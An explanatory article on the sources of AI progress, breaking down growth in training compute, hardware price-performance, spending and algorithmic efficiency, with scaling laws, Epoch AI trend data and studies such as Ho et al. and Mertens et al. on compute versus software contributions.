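# What drives AI progress: hardware, algorithms and brain-inspired computing

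## How AI progress is divided into hardware, spending and software

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters on examples to improve the network's predictions. To make these networks better, developers have bought more and faster chips, run them for longer, found better designs and training methods, and gathered better data. How much each of these contributed matters for any forecast, because money, better chip designs and new ideas could run short at different times.

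### Training compute and the scaling law

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and for such a model a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

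The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this shortcut against an itemised count for six models and found it accurate to within about 10%. Their own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some 850 times as much as Chinchilla.

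A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts what a developer gets for this effort. The one from Hoffmann and colleagues reads:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the error added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the error added by training on a finite amount of text. From more than 400 training runs, the team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, returns diminish steeply. Doubling the parameters reduces the error from model size by only about 21%, and doubling the text reduces the error from limited data by only about 18%.

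Chinchilla's predecessor, Gopher, used nearly the same training compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Gopher's higher loss comes mostly from the data term (0.25 against 0.16). In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The gain counts as software because it came from dividing the same compute differently between model size and training text, not from better chips or a bigger budget.

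*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts poorly for runs much larger than those used to fit it, and that the error grows with the difference in size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

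### Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

Software progress is the reduction over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new training method needs a third as much compute as the old one, a developer who adopts it and uses the same amount of compute as before can match a rival who uses the old method with three times as much. Researchers account for this with a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software since a reference date.

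"Software" here includes both data and algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) call improvements in both "algorithmic progress", but they acknowledge that their method cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. They multiplied N and D in the scaling law above by separate factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date, then fitted the result to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which researchers usually round to a gain of 3× a year.

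Comparing two particular methods requires a finer measure, the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) expresses it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs 2 × 10^19, then f is 5 at that budget.

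The value of f may not be 5 at another budget. On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten, the old method traces a rising line. The new method may trace a parallel line to the left of it, so that the horizontal gap between them, and therefore f, is constant. But the new line may also be steeper, with a small gap at small budgets that widens as budgets grow, so that f rises with C. A laboratory that tested such a method only on small models would see little of its benefit.

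Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns when they compared two designs for language models. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer, the design that has dominated the field since its introduction in 2017, relates the tokens of a passage directly to one another and can process them in parallel during training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. However, when the team took a modern Transformer and reversed four refinements made since 2017, the slope hardly changed, so those refinements amount to a modest parallel shift. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so any estimate of the gap at the scale of a commercial system is an extrapolation.

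If steeper slopes account for much of the gain, the rate of software progress depends on the compute budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubles about every 13 months at a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, considerably slower than the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes much the same distinction, between "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" advances.

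### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Frontier progress means raising the best existing capability, while catch-up progress means reaching an existing capability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why the two can run at different speeds. Once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. They also know that the goal is reachable, and often know something about how the first laboratory reached it. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy. But if extra compute improves capability very little at the frontier, a good idea may improve it as much as an enormous amount of compute would.

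Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to nearly match an existing model without improving the best available model. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. This thirtyfold reduction overstates the savings, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself.

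Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well older methods would have done with today's budget. But catch-up figures still depend on the target chosen. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI objects that an easier target would have made software look less important, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute.

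### Where the extra compute comes from

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). This growth comes both from chips that do more computation per dollar and from companies spending more, so it would be misleading to attribute it all to "better hardware".

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the length of the training run, and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves in practice. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI found growth of 1.69× a year in the number of chips, 1.53× in the length of runs and 1.41× in speed per chip. Utilisation seems to have risen by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable figures, and Epoch AI left it out of the main calculation. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts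 your claims*, likewise finds that utilisation varied less than twofold over six years. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the trend in run length to reach that limit around 2027.

The other way is to count money. Training compute is then dollars spent, times peak computation per dollar, times utilisation. More chips and longer runs both count as spending, since doubling the size of the cluster or the length of the run roughly doubles the cost. Part of the gain in chip speed also counts as spending. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI puts the improvement per dollar at 37 times.

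Price-performance, the computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys, is the part that one can fairly credit to better hardware. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, estimates that it grows 1.3× a year for leading data-centre chips. According to Epoch AI, that calculation includes the price of the server around the chip. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.49× a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. It excludes servers, weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, and relies on specification sheets. Growth was uneven over that period. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Because the data cover only twelve quarters and include one big jump, they are weak evidence of a trend.

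The cost of training is growing 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If compute per dollar grows 1.3× a year, training compute grows about 4.6×; if it grows 1.49×, training compute grows about 5.2×. The two accounts are therefore roughly consistent, and on either figure most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending.

### Shares in logarithms

Gains in compute and software multiply, so we can use logarithms to turn their product into a sum and calculate each one's share of progress. If compute grows 5× a year and software 3×, effective compute grows 15×. The base-10 logarithms of 5 and 3 are 0.70 and 0.48, which add up to 1.18, the logarithm of 15. Compute therefore accounts for 0.70 of the 1.18, or 59%, and software for the other 41%. If software instead grows 10× a year, its logarithm is 1.00, and the shares reverse to 41% for compute and 59% for software.

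Price-performance is part of compute's share, and its contribution is calculated the same way. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.11, which is about 10% of the total in the first case and 7% in the second. In the table, compute stays at 5× a year and the rest varies.

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share | Software's share | Price-performance at 1.3× (within compute's share) | Price-performance at 1.49× (within compute's share) |
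|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 70% | 30% | 11% | 17% |
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% | 59% | 7% | 10% |
| 50× | 250× | 29% | 71% | 5% | 7% |

Growth in compute is the least contested input. Epoch AI gives the 5× a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, and using its figure of about 4.2× for leading models since 2018 would only lower compute's share in the second row from 59% to 57%. Estimates of software progress are less settled. The 3× comes from Ho and colleagues and describes pre-training, the first pass over general text. The 10× is a personal best guess published in Epoch AI's newsletter. It also includes post-training, the further training that follows, and has an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, which spans every row of the table. Little public data exists on the compute used for post-training. This gap matters because the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare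 and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

The logarithmic split is also a convention, and other methods give different answers. For 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues compared a millionfold growth in physical compute with a software gain worth about 22,000×, which gives compute somewhat under two thirds of the credit on a logarithmic scale. They then estimated how much each factor had reduced the models' prediction error, using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. Both methods assume that the two factors can be separated. If a new design pays off only at large budgets, the gain depends on both the design and the budget, so any division of the credit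 is partly arbitrary.

### Three views

Neuromorphic hardware would change the price-performance term. These chips copy features of the brain, such as units that communicate in brief pulses, memory placed beside the computing circuits, and activity only when a signal arrives. Their designers mainly hope to save energy, which would lower the cost of computation when electricity is included.

Researchers and forecasters draw different conclusions from these quantities. Some hold that growing computation drives progress, and that most new ideas matter because bigger budgets make them useful. Others hold that better software contributes as much as computation, or more. A third view is that brain-inspired chips are the next source of gains, as conventional chips approach their limits.

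## The view that growing computation drives progress

Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to exploit more computation had been the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. He attributed this to Moore's law, by which he meant the exponential fall in the cost of computation, not just the original observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it outperform those systems. Sutton gives the example of chess, where in 1997 a program that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,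 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

Scaling laws have since made the case more quantitative. Developers can use them to estimate how much a larger computing budget will improve a model before they train it, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. On this view, computation also deserves part of the credit that usually goes to software, because some designs gain a larger advantage as computing budgets grow, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

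### How fast computation has grown

In September 2010, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a language model that took about 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP to train. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly ten billion times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

Growth slowed once models passed about 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI tentatively explains that when developers first realised neural networks improved with scale, they could make quick gains by enlarging small clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Beyond that point, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI's trend also leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, because they used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them changes the shape of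 the curve. Since 2020, the compute used to train the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If the trend holds, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Larger training runs need larger machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems that held AI chips on a single campus and could train large models. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year from 2019 to 2025. Among the leading systems in January 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had the most chips, with 27,648. It drew 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, drew about 300 megawatts and had cost an estimated $7 billion. The dataset covers only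 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the growth rate is based on 57 leading systems.

Faster growth in company machines and longer training runs can account for training compute growing 4× to 5× a year while machine performance overall grew 2.5×. Companies run nearly all of the largest training jobs, and the performance of their machines, measured in each machine's fastest number format, grew 3.0× a year, faster than that of government and university machines. Training runs also lengthened by about 1.4× a year, which brings the combined growth to about 4.2× a year. Throughout the period, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

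According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, Colossus had the computing capacity of about 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed its successor, Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosed total power capacity to estimate that the company's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve its users.

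The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their computing power faster than the world total because their revenue and funding let them take a larger share of it.

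### What makes a new chip faster

Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic circuits into the same area of silicon, and each transistor uses less energy when it switches. This part of the gain is closest to the original Moore's law. Yet AI chips have improved faster than general-purpose processors. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to the fact that neural networks mostly multiply matrices (grids of numbers), so designers can optimise the chip for that one operation.

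Modern AI chips have dedicated matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. An ordinary processor core handles a few numbers per instruction and spends much of its time and energy fetching instructions and data. A matrix unit multiplies two blocks of numbers at once. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiplications but needs only 32 input numbers, so the unit uses each number it fetches four times, and more often with larger blocks.

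Shorter numbers also help. A 16-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 32-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length. But shorter numbers are less precise, and rounding errors can disrupt training, so developers usually keep some of the calculation in a longer format. Between 2019 and 2025 they moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training and partly on to 8-bit. Epoch AI finds that new number formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the performance of company supercomputers grew 2.7× a year in 16-bit and 3.0× a year when each machine is measured at its fastest format, which suggests that shorter formats contributed a factor of roughly 1.1 a year.

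A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again. The chip's arithmetic circuits are idle while they wait for this data, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, often limits the speed. AI chips therefore carry stacks of fast memory next to the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1× a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×. Peak arithmetic speed thus understates how much better the newer chips are at running models.

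Links between chips determine how many of them can work on the same model. Developers split a large model and its training data across many chips, which must exchange results at every step, so a slow link delays them all. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google model from 2016 that used 800 GPUs with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 in 2024. OpenAI needed more compute for GPT-4.5, released in 2025, than any one of its clusters could provide. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying the company had to train the model across several clusters.

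### Cheaper chips and more of them

Estimates of price-performance differ partly because they measure different gains. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak 32-bit speed and purchase price, so it leaves out the faster number formats developers now use and the cost of electricity. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49× a year uses each chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers scores no better on this measure, so developers who switched to shorter formats gained more than 1.49× a year.

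Price also depends on who is buying. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e provided about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google pays only the cost of procuring its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's relatively high profit margin. If competition cut that margin, measured price-performance would jump even if the chips didn't improve.

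Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. For whole supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that efficiency improved 1.34× a year, so the same performance needs about 25% less power each year. Almost all of the gain came from the chips, since cooling and power conversion already wasted little. Because total performance grew much faster than efficiency, the power needs of the leading systems still doubled every year.

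On a logarithmic scale, buying more chips accounts for about half of the growth in supercomputer performance, because the number of chips and the speed of each both grew 1.6× a year. On the same scale, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, about 33% to longer runs and about 27% to faster chips. Cheaper computation contributes less than faster chips do, because faster chips also cost more. If training compute grows 5× a year, price-performance accounts for 16% of that growth if it improves 1.3× a year, and 25% if it improves 1.49× a year.

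Sutton expected falling costs to make more computation available, but most of the recent growth came from companies spending more on it. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for larger machines, the machines produce more capable models, and the models attract users and further investment. The modern form of the view therefore depends on returns high enough to sustain investment, as well as on better chips.

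### A test on 809 language models

Rising compute and rising capability could go together without one causing the other. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from other influences, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, adjusted for random guessing. They calculated training compute with the usual formula and then fitted this equation:

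logit(score) = constant + β × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, score/(1 − score). It accounts for the fact that scores cannot exceed 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods. The developer effect captures any lasting advantage of one company, the "secret sauce" of the title. This may include better data or access to a stronger model to learn from. The residual captures what is specific to a single model.

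The team estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The equation can also convert the other effects into compute. The effect for the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, and dividing this by 0.79 gives 0.88. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would therefore have needed 10^0.88, or about 7.5, times as much compute to match a model from the last period.

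The paper's main finding is that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. The table shows, in log-odds, how much each part of the equation contributed to two changes: the rise in the best score in the data between the first and last periods, and developers' ability to score at least 15% with a much smaller model.

| Contribution to the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
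|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, as published | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. GPT-4.5 was trained with about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, but it used that compute relatively inefficiently for an OpenAI model, which explains the −1.3.

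This is good evidence that scale mattered most for this kind of model. The 80–90% figure comes from dividing up the scores of two models, with compute making up 77% of the score for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. It does not mean that compute explains 80–90% of the differences among leading models released at the same time. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained by compute, date or developer.

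The result also depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That is eight times the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, and β stays the same, compute's contribution drops from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the total. Compute also made the largest contribution when the team left out all the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, but that check is hard to rely on because the published contributions add up to 1.2 while the stated total is 2.5.

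The best-funded developers can afford better data and more researchers as well as more chips. The developer effect controls for this advantage only if the advantage is constant across a company's models. If a company's largest models also had its best data and training methods, the estimated effect of compute includes part of that benefit.

Scale-dependent innovations, whose value rises with the compute budget, cause a similar problem. They would make β rise over time, because each extra unit of compute would yield more. The team found no statistically significant change in β, but their estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, and the uncertainty is wide enough to allow either no change or a large one. The estimate of shared progress is also crude. The effect for the middle period is 0.70, about the same as for the last, so on these numbers the entire 7.5-fold gain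 came by the middle period.

Finally, Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Adding back the ten reasoning models in their data made frontier progress less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics, compute's share was lower, at 73–75%, and shared progress was worth 11× instead of 7.5×.

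### Smaller models and the role of technique

Technique matters much more away from the frontier. Flan-UL2, which Google released early in 2023, took about 10^23.1 FLOP to train. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with about 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to that reduction. When the analysis included smaller developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

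As with DistilBERT, these figures overstate the saving, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and then training the result on the larger model's outputs.

Developers also differ greatly in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from each unit of compute as small developers do, and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much from each unit of compute as models at the 10th. This gap suggests that developers could still gain a lot from better training methods. But the team concludes that efficiency gains have mostly produced cheaper models, and that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute growth slows.

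### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably took less compute to train. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

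GPT-4.5 may have gained about as much from its extra compute as past trends implied, although it disappointed many people. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the benefit of more pre-training from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, a period short enough for methods to have changed little. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did as well as this estimate implied or slightly better. OpenAI's problem was that Anthropic had a smaller model that seemed better at coding.

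Epoch AI explains GPT-5 by a change in how much post-training compute improves a model. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made extra post-training far more effective, so a developer could cut pre-training compute to roughly a tenth and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of old-style post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the test.

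OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. But post-training a large model takes more experiments, computing time and high-quality training tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. It therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

The explanation is plausible, but it gives considerable support to the view that algorithms drive progress. A new technique that replaces nine tenths of pre-training is software progress, and in this case it outweighed a reduction in compute. The compute view is still right that the technique works by using more compute, and that the gains available for little compute soon run out. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute used for reasoning post-training grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it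 equals pre-training after eight months and can then grow only about as fast as the total compute budget.

GPT-5 was also less exceptional than it seems. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 5× a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its best competitors. Compute for the best models therefore grew much more slowly in those years than compute for the largest runs.

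Defenders of the compute view can answer that we should count all the compute used to develop a model, not just the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. If those experiments produced the new post-training techniques, compute still drove progress, though less directly. This version of the view is harder to test because companies rarely publish how much compute their experiments use.

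### What is known about 2026 models

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale post-training productively. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, and Epoch AI reported that it ranked first on Epoch's index of model capabilities. The prediction remains unconfirmed because there is no reliable public figure for the model's training compute.

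Developers rarely disclose such figures. In 2025, however, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Only outside guesses are public for Anthropic's much more capable Claude Mythos. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train. That would be roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute, but could still be a large jump for Anthropic, whose earlier models may have been below the trend.

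## The view that better software contributes as much as computation

If training compute grows 5× a year, software contributes equally on a logarithmic scale only if it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 5 each year. Published estimates of this reduction range from less than 2× a year to about 60×, partly because researchers have measured different things.

In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland puts software's share of progress at 55%, based on his best guess that software improves 6.3× a year and compute grows 4.5×. He also reports that Anson Ho, the Epoch AI researcher who led two of the main studies, informally put the share at about half.

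### Measurements before large language models

Computer scientists first compared the contributions of software and hardware in other fields. In 2013, Katja Grace surveyed six areas of computing, including chess programs, factoring large numbers and machine learning, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware.

Ho and colleagues describe a more direct comparison from 2020, which used programs that search for values that make a complicated logical formula true. Researchers ran programs from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. But progress varies greatly between fields. In a study of more than 100 families of algorithms, only 30–43%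 had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size.

Hernandez and Brown published the first well-known measurement for neural networks in 2020. They rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means it halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They also found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 machine translation model with 61 times less compute, a larger gain over a shorter period.

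Epoch AI estimates that a different benchmark or target score could have changed the measured pace by about a factor of ten.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a formula, similar to a scaling law, to the results of many image classifiers, which avoided the need to choose a performance target. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses this estimate and gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25–70% of the improvement in image classification to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to larger datasets. Algorithms and compute seem to have mattered about equally for vision, although the ranges are wide.

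### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, 25 of which they tested themselves. Only 231 had all the necessary information: publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and error on one of three standard tests. Two of the tests use Wikipedia articles, and the third uses an older collection called the Penn Treebank. To stop a few papers from dominating the result, they used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

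They then fitted this version of the scaling law:

L = A/(N × e^(g × t))^α + B/(D × e^(h × t))^β

As before, L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. The new terms are t, the number of years since a reference date, and g and h, the rates at which better software reduces the parameters and training text needed to reach a given error. If h is 0.9, for example, a developer needs e^(−0.9), or about 41%, of the text needed to reach the same error a year earlier. The team left out E, the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because they could not estimate it from their data. Including it made little difference to the result.

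Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up:

halving time of required compute = ln 2/(g + h)

In the published fit, g is about 0.06 and h is about 0.90. Together they imply that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 0.72 years, or a little under nine months. The team's median estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7× reduction in compute each year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same range, 2–6×.

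The total is more reliable than its parts, g and h. Neither part differs significantly from zero, because the data fit almost as well if one is higher and the other lower. The team also tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted results left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. When the team instead tracked the compute needed to match three particular models, they found halving times of about 15, 6 and 7 months.

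Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of the Transformer by assuming that it lowers error by the same proportion in every model that uses it. The best fit was a reduction of only 4.6%. But error falls so slowly with extra compute that an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) to match a Transformer. Epoch AI equates this gain with almost two years of average software progress.

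Ho and colleagues used scaling laws to estimate the gain from Chinchilla. They compared the lowest error a developer could reach under the earlier guidance on model size with the lowest error under the Chinchilla rule. They estimated that switching to the newer rule reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2, from 2019, and by a factor of 4 for one on the scale of PaLM, Google's large 2022 model. Epoch AI equates these reductions with 8 to 16 months of progress.

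Even so, the study found that compute had contributed more than software, and that software's share had fallen. Better software accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a typical 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but about 7% of the improvement between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in software progress after the Transformer appeared, so they think software's share fell mainly because developers began to increase compute much faster.

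They also warn against extending the trend over many years. At the estimated pace, software improvements from 2014 to 2023 would be equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. One reason may be that nobody trained the early designs with enough compute for such a comparison.

### Differences between laboratories

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good software in a given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result. Mertens and colleagues found large differences between developers, with some needing up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

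If the laboratories with the best software also collect the most training text, their models will do well for both reasons. The formula includes no measure of each laboratory's software, so it would attribute the combined effect to the text and overestimate β, the benefit of more text. The rate of software progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so overestimating β would make software progress look slower than it is.

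The error could also go the other way. A laboratory with excellent software may already have the best product and see no reason to gather more text, while a weaker rival uses an enormous dataset to try to catch up. Large datasets then look less useful than they are, and software progress looks faster than it is. Whitfill thinks either pattern is plausible.

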